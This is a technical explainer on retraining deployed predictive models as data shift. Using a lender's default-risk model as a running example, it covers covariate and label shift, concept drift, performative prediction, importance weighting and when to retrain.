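# Retraining deployed models as data changes, and its limits when the model causes the change

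## Why deployed models go out of date

A predictive model uses a description of a case to estimate an outcome that nobody yet knows. Lenders use such models to judge whether an applicant will repay, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Training fits the model to past cases, but its accuracy tends to fall once it is in use because new cases gradually stop resembling the old ones. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the model on newer data and deploying the updated version for as long as the model is in service. How well this works depends on why the data changed, and above all on whether the model itself caused the change.

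### Training and the assumption behind it

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants by their risk of default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with a bank of this kind, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a guiding example. For each applicant, the lender records income, existing debt and months since the last missed payment, which together make up the features x. The outcome y is 1 if the borrower defaults within a year and 0 otherwise. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, that maps x to a score, the estimated probability of default. The lender grants a loan when the score is below 0.20 and charges more interest for higher scores.

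Training means choosing θ so that the scores fit past loans. A loss function measures the misfit on a single case. With squared loss, (y − score)², a score of 0.10 costs 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if the borrower defaults. The average loss over a whole distribution D of cases is the risk:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Training searches for the θ with the lowest average loss on past loans. In deployment, the lender uses that θ to guess y from x for new applicants.

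A low loss on past loans implies a low loss on future ones only if both come from the same D. The standard theory assumes that they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that it treats the process that generates the data as fixed and unaffected by any model's predictions. Practitioners have long known that this assumption can fail. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that in many real classification problems, perhaps most, the training cases are not a random draw from the population to which the model will be applied. He thought this mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On ten randomly selected data sets, linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the oldest formal classification method, achieved at least 85 per cent of the improvement over a naive rule that the best method he could find achieved.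 He argued that the small remaining gain can easily disappear when the population changes.

Sometimes the assumption fails before the model is in use. The textbook chapter *Considering the Environment* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but those differences would not help a doctor tell a sick man of seventy from a healthy one.

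### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. To say what kind of difference it is, researchers split the joint distribution of features and outcomes into factors, which they can do in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

For the lender, p(x) is the mix of applicants, and p(y|x) is the default rate among applicants with given features. The overall default rate is p(y), and p(x|y) is the mix of features among defaulters or among repayers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, classifies shifts by which of these distributions changes and which stays the same.

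In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the lender starts advertising to recent graduates. Applicants become younger and their incomes lower, but an applicant with a given income, debt and payment history is as likely to default as before. The model can still become less accurate overall, even though the right score for every applicant is unchanged, because it only approximates that score. If low incomes were rare among the old loans, errors on them had little effect on the training loss, so the model may fit them poorly. Those errors matter much more now that low incomes are common. The classical correction is importance weighting, which makes old cases count for more in training when they resemble the new applicants.

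In **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the share of future defaulters among applicants rises from 5 to 10 per cent, while the distribution of features within each group, defaulters and repayers, stays the same. For an applicant whose features are three times as common among defaulters as among repayers, the probability of default by Bayes' rule was 3 × 0.05 / (3 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 14 per cent. It is now 3 × 0.10 / (3 × 0.10 + 0.90), or 25 per cent. The old model still predicts 14 per cent, so if the lender's threshold lies between the two figures, it grants a loan it should have refused.

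**Concept drift** is a change over time in p(y|x), the relation between features and outcome. For example, when living costs rise, borrowers default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income and debt. A lender's model trained on last year's data then underestimates the risk of default, even for applicants like those in its training data.

Papers define concept drift differently. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls any change in p(y|x) real concept drift, whether or not p(x) also changes. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) uses "concept shift" only when p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays fixed, and "dataset shift" when both change. The wider definition suits a lender better, since a recession changes both who applies and who defaults. It does create some overlap between categories,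 because the label shift in the example above also changed p(y|x) and so counts as concept drift.

The choice between assuming covariate shift and label shift depends partly on the direction of causation. *Considering the Environment* recommends assuming covariate shift where the features cause the outcome, and label shift where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Lending doesn't fit either case neatly, because heavy debt helps cause a default, while a recent missed payment looks more like an early symptom of one.

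The kinds of shift also differ in how soon anyone can notice them. A change in p(x) is visible in the applications on the day they arrive. If only p(y|x) changes, the applications look normal, and the evidence arrives only as borrowers default. In the extreme case, which the same chapter illustrates with cats and dogs, the inputs stay the same and every label flips, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone. No method can cope with arbitrary shift, so each one has to assume that something stays the same. Retraining also relies on such an assumption, though its users rarely state it.

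### The retraining loop

The lender's version of the loop has six steps.

1. Collect the applications and loans made since the last round.
2. Label them, which means waiting to see who defaults.
3. Fit a new model, usually on a recent stretch of data.
4. Check it against the current model on loans that the fitting step did not use.
5. Deploy it if it does better.
6. Repeat.

Gama and colleagues describe a shorter version of this cycle for data that arrive one case at a time. The system makes a prediction, diagnoses the error once the true outcome is known, updates the model, and repeats these steps indefinitely. When conditions change slowly, as when a traffic camera's lens wears, engineers can keep the existing parameters and adjust them with a few training steps on new data instead of retraining from scratch.

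Labels arrive later than features, so *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses two time cutoffs. Checks that need only features, such as a test for broken inputs, can use data up to the present moment t. Checks that need outcomes, such as accuracy, can use data only up to t − τ, where τ is the delay before a label arrives. For a lender that defines default over twelve months, the newest fully labelled loans are a year old.

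Checking a retrained model matters because it can be worse than the one it replaces, often because the data are faulty. If a software update makes one branch enter monthly income in the annual income field, the recorded p(x) changes sharply and the error rate climbs, much as it would under real drift. But the relation between income and default has not changed, so fitting a new model to the faulty records would be a mistake. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore put each new model through a two-stage trial on live cases and restore the old model if the new one fails.

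Bank supervisors describe much the same routine. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, advises banks to monitor whether a model still performs as expected and to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it if it does not. The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its reasons for monitoring include changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance and market conditions, but it does not separately list changes caused by the model itself.

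### Three causes of shift

**Some changes in the data would happen under any model, or with no model at all.** For example, wages fall, a large employer closes, or a new kind of loan comes on the market. A shop's recommender that worked all winter keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas because customers' demand has changed.

**People respond to the model.** *Considering the Environment* describes a hypothetical lender whose data link Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender uses this pattern to make decisions, applicants learn about it, and soon they all wear Oxfords but are no more creditworthy than before. When people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision, this is called a strategic response, or gaming. Another example is a borrower who rearranges payments to suit the scoring formula.

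A model can change the outcomes it predicts even when no one is acting strategically. For example, a lender may charge a higher interest rate to a borrower with a high risk score, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues think this effect might be manageable if the model predicted default at a given interest rate, but they consider strategic changes harder to fix. Sometimes changing the outcome is the goal. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can intervene and help them graduate.

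*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the effects of a model's decisions by what they change. A decision can change who applies, for example when people in a group that is often refused stop applying. It can change a person's real circumstances, or only their recorded features, as when repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score. It can also change the outcome directly, as when a loan's interest rate affects whether the borrower repays.

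**The model's decisions determine which outcomes the lender records.** The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Outcomes that exist only for the cases a decision let through are called selective labels. They also occur outside lending. For example, an employer finds out how good the people it hired are, and the police record crime where they patrol. Even if the applicants have not changed, the accepted borrowers in the training data differ from the full range of people who apply. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that a scoring model trained on accepted cases does worse when a lender applies it to all applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) adds that this difference impedes evaluation as well as training. That undermines the fourth step of the loop, because the loans the lender sets aside for checking are also accepted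 loans.

Shifts of the last two kinds are model-caused. In the research literature, predictions that influence the outcomes they are about are called performative.

### Why the cause matters

Retraining relies on the next period resembling the latest data. When outside events change the data, this roughly holds if the change is slow, and the model's error comes from lag. Suppose default rates rise by one percentage point a year and a lender retrains every year on its newest labelled loans. Those loans are a year old when the new model goes live and two years old when it is replaced, so its predicted default rates are one to two points too low. Retraining more often reduces this error. Monthly retraining would bring it close to one point, but it can't go lower because the labels take a year to arrive.

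Now suppose the economy stays the same, but the lender charges more interest to borrowers with higher risk scores, which makes them more likely to default. For one group of borrowers, let the default rate be 0.10 + 0.2 × score, where the second term is the effect of the interest rate. If the model scores them at 0.10, 12 per cent default. The lender retrains the model, the score rises to 0.12, the interest rate rises with it, and 12.4 per cent default. The retrained model fitted the latest data exactly but was out of date as soon as the lender deployed it, because those data reflected borrowers' responses to the interest rate set under the previous model. Retraining more often doesn't remove this kind of error, because each deployment changes the default rate again.

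In this example the error shrinks from 2 points to 0.4, and retraining looks like a good policy. If each point on the score had added more than one point to the default rate, the error would have grown with every round. Whether retraining converges therefore depends on how strongly the model affects the data.

Retraining can also fail because of selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for some cases. If a lender's model wrongly gives self-employed applicants a 0.25 probability of default and the lender refuses them all, the next training set will contain no new loans to the self-employed that could show the estimate was too high. Waiting longer or collecting more of the same data does not help.

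These situations can look alike on a chart of monthly losses. Perdomo and colleagues observe that practitioners retrain in response to shift, whatever its cause, and often regard retraining as a "cat and mouse game of chasing a moving target".

### From concept drift to performative prediction

Work on learning from changing data goes back at least to Schlimmer and Granger in 1986 and Widmer and Kubat in 1996, whom Gama and colleagues cite for concept drift. By the time of their survey, there were many algorithms but, they complained, no settled vocabulary, and different communities were reinventing similar methods under different names. These communities shared the premise that change comes unexpectedly and from outside the system, and they studied how quickly a system could detect a change and adapt to it.

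Economists had considered much earlier that a prediction might itself cause the change. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described, and concluded that such forecasting was impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published prediction could still come true. If the prediction and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the published prediction, then a graph of outcome against prediction must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the two are equal. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, machine learning researchers overlooked this debate for decades.

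In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues brought the two lines of research together and named the subject performative prediction. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes an utterance that does something, as "I apologise" does. Their paper replaces the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The shift then depends on which model the lender chooses, and one can ask where repeated retraining leads, a question that the concept-drift literature had not analysed. The basic version makes the severe simplification that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the lender deploys it and whatever came before, and that the economy never changes on its own. A real lender faces a changing economy, applicants who adapt and missing outcomes all at once.

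## Reweighting old data to match new inputs

A lender whose advertising has brought in recent graduates can't retrain on their loans until it knows whether they repaid. But if only p(x) has changed, its old loans are still good evidence. They contain the different kinds of borrower in the wrong proportions, which the lender can correct with weights.

### The weighting identity

Let p_old(x) be the mix of features in the training data and p_new(x) the mix among new cases. The expected loss on new cases averages over the new features and, at each x, over the possible outcomes:

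E_new[ℓ(θ; x, y)] = ∫∫ ℓ(θ; x, y) p(y|x) p_new(x) dy dx.

Multiplying and dividing by p_old(x) turns this into an average over old cases:

E_new[ℓ(θ; x, y)] = ∫∫ [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] ℓ(θ; x, y) p(y|x) p_old(x) dy dx = E_old[w(x) ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The ratio w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x) is the importance weight. The derivation relies on covariate shift only in using the same p(y|x) for old and new cases. It also needs p_old(x) to be above zero wherever p_new(x) is, to avoid dividing by zero. It doesn't require a particular kind of model, so the lender can use the weights to measure the loss of a finished model or to train a new one by minimising the weighted average loss.

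Suppose the lender has 1,000 old cases from two groups of customers, and its current model makes more mistakes on group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases | 800 | 200 |
| Share of old cases | 80% | 20% |
| Share of new cases | 20% | 80% |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 | 0.80/0.20 = 4 |

The expected error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent on the old mix and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17 per cent on the new mix, although the model's error rate within each group is unchanged. Weighting the old cases gives the same 17 per cent without any new outcomes: (800 × 0.25 × 0.05 + 200 × 4 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.17.

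This estimate is less precise than the number of cases suggests, because it depends mostly on the 200 cases from group B. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 3,250 ≈ 308.

The weighted cases are equivalent to roughly 308 unweighted ones. The standard error of the 17 per cent estimate is about 2.3 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled cases from the new mix, it would be 1.2.

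### Estimating the weights

With two groups, the lender can find the weights by counting. But real applicants differ in dozens of features, and estimating the densities p_old and p_new separately becomes very hard as the number of features grows. The usual shortcut is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

1. Pool the old and new inputs, marking the old ones 0 and the new ones 1. This step needs no outcomes.
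2. Train a classifier, such as logistic regression, that estimates the probability π(x) that a case with features x is new.
3. Convert that probability into a weight: w(x) = (n_old/n_new) × π(x)/(1 − π(x)).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Among pooled cases with features x, the odds of being new are n_new p_new(x) to n_old p_old(x), so multiplying by n_old/n_new leaves the ratio of the densities. Suppose 500 new applications have arrived, 100 from group A and 400 from group B. In group B, 400 of the 600 pooled cases are new, so the odds are 2 and the weight is 2 × 1,000/500 = 4. In group A, the odds are 100 to 800 and the weight is 0.25. Without the correction for sample sizes, every weight would be half as large. The weighted loss would still be lowest at the same θ, but the estimated error would be 8.5 per cent instead of 17.

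The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, and a classifier that separates the old and new cases sharply may not provide that. A flexible classifier can memorise the old cases it was trained on and give them probabilities near zero of being new, which makes their weights too small. Cross-fitting guards against this by splitting the data into parts and computing the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the others, as *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that classifier-based weights are sensitive to poor calibration and vary widely when old and new inputs overlap little. It instead uses kernel mean matching, which looks for weights that make the averages of many functions of the features match between the old and new cases, without estimating the density of either.

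### When training needs weights

Whether weights improve the trained model depends on whether it is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true relation between features and outcome. Suppose the risk of default falls steeply as income rises from a low level and then flattens out. A straight line can't follow both parts, so it fits the flat part if most old borrowers had high incomes. Giving more weight to the low earners makes the line fit the steep part better, which is where the new applicants are.

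A well-specified model, one that contains the true relation, requires no such compromise. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives a short argument for this. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss at every x, and therefore the lowest average over any mix of x. The same θ is then best for both the old and new data, and ordinary training finds it given enough old cases, so weights would only add noise. Shimodaira (2000) had already proved, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, that with a well-specified model and a large sample, no weighting of the likelihood does better than leaving it unweighted.

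That result left open whether another method could do better, and what happens in small samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that for a broad class of well-specified models no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Once the sample size n is large enough, the excess loss on new cases is of order Tr(I_new I_old⁻¹)/n, where I_old and I_new measure how much information old and new cases carry about the parameters. Without any shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. It grows when the new cases depend heavily on parameters that the old cases carry little information about. Ge, Tang and colleagues also found that weighted likelihood can be the optimal choice for misspecified models.

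They also suggest that modern models are large enough to be approximately well specified, which would make weights mostly unnecessary. A large model can indeed fit U-shaped or wavy relations, but their theorem covers models with a fixed set of parameters, and they cite a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for flexible kernel methods. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) take the more cautious view that any model used in practice is misspecified to some degree.

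Even a perfectly specified model's average loss depends on the mix of cases, so the lender needs to weight its validation data to measure loss on the new mix, whether or not it needs to weight its training data.

### Large weights

The weights average 1 over the old data, so the harm from weighting depends on how unequal they are. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) showed that the second moment of the weights, E_old[w²], largely governs how fast weighted training converges. In the example, the second moment is 3.25, and dividing the 1,000 cases by it gives the effective sample size of 308. If only 20 of the 1,000 old cases had come from group B, each would have a weight of 40, the second moment would be about 32 and the effective sample size would be about 31.

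With continuous features, the variance of the weights can be infinite. Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier on points in a plane, where both the old and the new data formed two bell-shaped clusters. Weighted training worked when the old clusters had 0.75 times the spread of the new ones, but at 0.3 times the spread, the error stayed close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 training points. The variance is finite only if this ratio is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. They also analysed a one-dimensional case where the new data have ten times the spread of the old. In a sample of m old cases, the most extreme one has a weight of order m^0.99, while all m weights add up to about m on average, so a handful of outliers determines which model training selects.

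One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1, which reduces variance but introduces bias. At λ = 0 every case counts equally, and at λ = 1 the weights are unchanged. With λ = 0.5 the lender's weights become 0.5 and 2, which raises the effective sample size from 308 to 640. But it also treats the new mix as 50/50, so the estimated error is 12.5 per cent instead of 17.

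Sugiyama and colleagues use flattened weights for training and full weights for choosing λ. Ordinary cross-validation tests each candidate λ on held-out old data, so its scores reflect the old mix of inputs. Their version weights the errors on those held-out cases. They proved that, if the weights are known, this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the loss on new data for any model, loss function or training method. In a simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curve and tested its predictions near the edge of the training data. The mean test error was 0.077 when λ was chosen by weighted cross-validation, close to the 0.069 possible with hindsight, and 0.356 when it was chosen by ordinary cross-validation.

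The gains on real data were smaller. The same authors tested the method on 14 data sets from brain-computer interfaces, which use a classifier to infer a person's intended movement from electrical signals on the scalp. The signals had shifted between the training and test sessions. Weighting with the chosen λ reduced errors in 5 of the 14 cases, increased them in 1 and made no difference in 8. The improvements ranged from 0.6 to 5 percentage points on test sets of at most 126 recordings, so some may be due to chance.

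Instead of choosing a single λ, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a model at each of several values and average the predictions, using the data to set how much each one counts. For misspecified linear models, they prove that the average does as well in large samples as the best combination of the candidates. If the model is well specified, a suitable penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit. This is useful because a lender rarely knows whether its model is well specified.

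Capping the largest weights is simpler and common. Cortes and colleagues found that capping made no difference in their experiment until they capped the top 1 per cent of weights, which made results worse. They expect capping to help when large weights come from estimation error, and to help less when the true weights are large.

Some large weights come from features that are irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose nearly all old borrowers applied at a branch and most new applicants use a phone. The channel almost identifies the period an application comes from, so the few old phone applicants get enormous weights, even if the channel is unrelated to default. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first learn a short summary of the features that predicts the outcome, then compute weights from the summary alone. If 20 features affect the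 outcome only through 2 combinations and the relations are moderately smooth (an index of 2 in their theory), halving their bound on the excess error takes about 4,000 times as much data with all the features but only 8 times as much with the summary. Their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared on six data sets. If the summary leaves out something relevant, however, the relation between summary and outcome can differ between old and new data even when p(y|x) has not changed.

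### Missing overlap

Reweighting cannot help with a kind of case that the old data do not contain. Suppose 30 per cent of new applicants are students and the lender has never lent to a student. The correct weights for its old borrowers average 0.7 instead of 1, because non-students make up only 70 per cent of the new applicants. Rescaling the weights to average 1 would hide the gap, and amounts to assuming that the model does as well on students as on everyone else.

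The blood-test start-up had the same problem, because no reweighting could make samples from university students represent healthy men of seventy. An analyst can check for this before retraining the model by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it separates them almost perfectly, there are probably regions where the two sets don't overlap, or a feature like the application channel distinguishes them. If that feature matters to the prediction, the lender needs outcomes from the region missing from the old data, and must rely on the model's extrapolation until it has them.

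### Neural networks that ignore weights

Weights affect a model by making some training errors count more than others. A large neural network can often classify every training case correctly, which leaves no errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this case by training networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavily weighted class more often. After enough passes through the data, this effect had mostly disappeared. Models with different weights agreed on 82 per cent of test images on average, close to the 78 per cent for models that differed only in their random starting point.

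*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains part of this theoretically. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters, and the cases nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary ends up as far as possible from those cases whatever the weights are, though the weights change how quickly training gets there. If the model can't separate the classes, the weights do affect the final solution.

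A network can memorise noisy outcomes, so noise does not necessarily restore the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 per cent of the training labels and still found that the weights had little influence. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of their influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. When they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while practitioners usually stop after three or four.

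Changing the composition of the training set did alter the networks' predictions, so subsampling may be an alternative to weighting. To match the new mix, the lender could keep all 200 old cases from group B and a random 50 from group A. That leaves 250 cases, fewer than the effective sample size of 308 under weighting.

These experiments weighted cases by class, so they bear more directly on label shift than on covariate shift. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated some of them with similar results and added a test of covariate shift. Networks had to tell animals from vehicles after the proportions of cats, dogs, cars and trucks changed. Weighting brought no benefit, but the test can't show whether weights help, because no method did better than guessing. Even the network trained without any shift was only about 50.3 per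 cent accurate. The concern applies only to training, so a lender can still use weights to estimate a network's loss on new applicants, however the network was trained.

### Checking the assumption with fresh labels

Reweighting depends on p(y|x) staying the same, and new inputs alone can't confirm that it has. Suppose the old default rate was 5 per cent, and the lender's model flagged 70 per cent of future defaulters and 10 per cent of repayers as risky, or 13 per cent of all applicants. This month it flags 16 per cent. If the lender assumes covariate shift and treats the flag as the only feature, flagged and unflagged applicants each default at their old rates, and the overall default rate has risen to about 5.8 per cent. If it assumes label shift, the model still flags 70 per cent of defaulters and 10 per cent of repayers, so the default rate q must satisfy 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.16. This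 gives q = 10 per cent, which fits the new applications as well as 5.8 per cent does.

A small batch of outcomes can show which of the two assumptions fits better. Among 400 randomly chosen new borrowers, about 23 would default under the first assumption and 40 under the second, a difference large enough that random variation would rarely obscure it. The first few hundred new loans reach the end of their year long before the lender has enough completed loans to retrain on. In other applications, such as sorting photographs, people can label a batch within hours.

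The lender can check the forecast of 17 per cent error in the same way. If the forecast is right, 200 fresh cases should contain about 34 errors. Chance affects both the fresh batch and the weighted estimate, so an error rate between roughly 10 and 24 per cent is compatible with the forecast. A rate of 28 per cent means that something is wrong, but the cause could be inaccurate weights rather than a change in p(y|x).

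Comparing old and new error rates within each group avoids that ambiguity because it doesn't use the weights. It also reveals changes that cancel out in the overall rate. If the error rate rose from 5 to 25 per cent in group A and fell from 20 to 15 per cent in group B, the overall rate on the new mix would still be 17 per cent. The lender would do better to label 100 cases from each group than 200 at random, which would include only about 40 from group A. Smaller changes need more labels. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent in group B, the lender would need around 500 newly labelled cases from that group, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

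With many features, the lender can pool old and new labelled cases and test whether adding the period to the features improves the prediction of default. If it does, p(y|x) has changed, perhaps because of a recession or because applicants have learned to improve their recorded features without becoming more likely to repay. Reweighting the old cases can't correct for this, so the lender has to fit the model to newer labels. New outcomes from accepted applicants can't show whether p(y|x) has also changed among those the lender refused.

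## Deciding when to retrain and on which data

Once the relation between features and outcomes has changed, the lender needs a model fitted to newer loans. It has to decide when to retrain, how far back the training data should go, and whether the new model is good enough to replace the old one.

### A fixed schedule

Most firms retrain on a schedule. The choice of interval is a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of using an old model. Let C be the cost of one retraining, including computing, labelling and the staff time spent checking the result. Suppose the daily loss from using an old model grows by a for every day since the last retraining. After t days the model loses at a day, so over an interval of T days the losses add up to aT²/2. Adding C and dividing by T gives

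average daily cost = C/T + aT/2.

The derivative, −C/T² + a/2, is zero at T = √(2C/a). With C = 200 and a = 4, the best interval is 10 days and the average cost is 20 + 20 = 40 a day. Retraining every 30 days would cost about 67 a day. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 days would cost only 50 a day, so the lender needs only a rough estimate of a. If its estimate is four times too high, it will retrain twice as often as it should and pay 25 per cent more than necessary.

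Late labels don't change the best retraining interval. If outcomes arrive τ days late, a new model starts with a daily loss of aτ, which raises the average by the same amount for any T. In the example, a delay of 30 days adds 120 a day, three times the cost that depends on the schedule.

The formula assumes that loss grows linearly and that retraining removes all of it except the part due to late labels. It also assumes drift does not depend on deployment. If each new model changes how borrowers behave, a is no longer a constant that the lender can estimate from past data.

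To estimate *a*, the lender can train models on data up to several past dates and test each one on later months. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022) reports such tests of four types of model on 32 data sets. Accuracy declined as the model aged in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations. In some, error grew no faster than linearly and occasionally fell again. In others it grew explosively, even though the data changed moderately and predictably. Drift in the data alone did not explain the decline, since some models performed very well despite it. So *a* depends on the model as well as the data, and a lender that changes model type should estimate it again.

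Sometimes a is close to zero. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on a year of sales data for 28,298 products in Walmart stores and 15,053 products from mostly online retailers, with schedules ranging from weekly retraining to none. For nearly all the models, forecast error rose by less than 5 per cent even without retraining, and on the second data set, retraining less than weekly improved accuracy. Error rose slightly more for forecasts of the range of likely sales, by up to 5 or 6 per cent. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often reduced computing time by about 75 per cent.

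Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand in both data sets. The models also took recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts followed demand even when their parameters were old. A credit model's inputs usually don't include a running record of recent defaults, so the lender can't assume that the model would lose accuracy as slowly.

Energy use is another reason to retrain less often. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) tested random forests that predict equipment failures and found that retraining frequency strongly affected their energy use over a year. It recommends designing applications that need less frequent retraining where the business allows it.

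### Triggers on input drift

The lender can retrain when its data change instead of on a schedule. An input-drift trigger compares recent applications with the training data and starts retraining when they differ by more than some limit. It can run every day because it doesn't need outcomes, but it misses changes in p(y|x) alone and can react to harmless changes.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found a harmless shift in a public fraud-detection data set of 590,000 transactions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, showed that 190 of the 428 features had shifted between the first and second half of the data. Yet the model's performance did not consistently get worse. Sample size probably explains part of this, because with 295,000 transactions in each half, a gap of only about half a percentage point is significant at the 0.001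 level Dasari used.

An alarm about changed inputs is therefore a better reason to investigate than to retrain automatically. The lender can check for broken data fields, estimate the model's loss on the new mix of cases by reweighting old ones, and label a small batch of new cases if their outcomes are available quickly.

### Triggers on measured loss

A trigger based on measured loss responds to the model's errors, so it can't work until outcomes are known. The simplest version retrains when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold. A more elaborate one, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent errors and signals a change when the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain.

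Dasari compared both triggers with a fixed schedule on simulated streams of 10,000 cases. The relation between features and outcome changed halfway through, either at once or over 1,000 cases, or it alternated between two states every 1,000 cases from then on. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times, and the model stayed frozen in between. A new model took between 11 and 520 cases to train and deploy. These are the average accuracies after the change, in per cent:

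| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Retraining on a schedule did best when the relation changed once. Retraining when the error crossed a threshold did best when changes recurred, but its 4-point lead over the schedule could be due to chance.

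Much of the threshold's poor performance comes from how Dasari set it. The policy retrained the model when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27 per cent, while the normal rate was 23.8 per cent. An error rate measured on 200 cases has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal and false alarms were inevitable. When deployment was fast, the policy used up all its retrainings before the relation changed.

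Slow deployment improved this policy's results because the policy could not start a new retraining while another was in progress. This spaced out the false alarms and left some retrainings for later. Accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3 per cent with the fastest deployment to 71.7 per cent with the slowest, about the same as with the schedule. A lender could get the same benefit by requiring a minimum gap between retrainings. It could also measure errors over 2,000 cases, which would reduce the standard error to about 1 point but make the trigger react more slowly.

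When change was gradual, ADWIN used only 30 per cent of its allowed retrainings because errors rose too slowly to create a clear difference between the older and newer parts of its window. On the fraud data, where 3.5 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, it used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings.

The fixed schedule also performed best on two real data sets, network traffic and consumer loans, though Dasari added artificial drift patterns to both. Dasari assumed in all the tests that labels arrive immediately. If labels arrived a year late, a loss trigger would respond to last year's problems, while scheduled retraining would still add the newest available outcomes. A sensible compromise is to retrain on a regular schedule and again after any large, confirmed rise in loss. Dasari suggests such combinations but did not test them.

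Under any retraining policy, preparing a model must take less time than the interval between retrainings. When preparation took 520 cases in the simulation and retraining was scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped.

### Whether a retraining is worth its cost

A detector can show that the error rate has changed, but the lender also needs to know whether retraining would save more than it costs. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) estimate this saving from the model's errors on recent labelled cases, giving more weight to cases similar to those it now has to predict. For example, if a property firm's customers ask only about mansions, a change in the price of studio flats gives the firm little reason to retrain.

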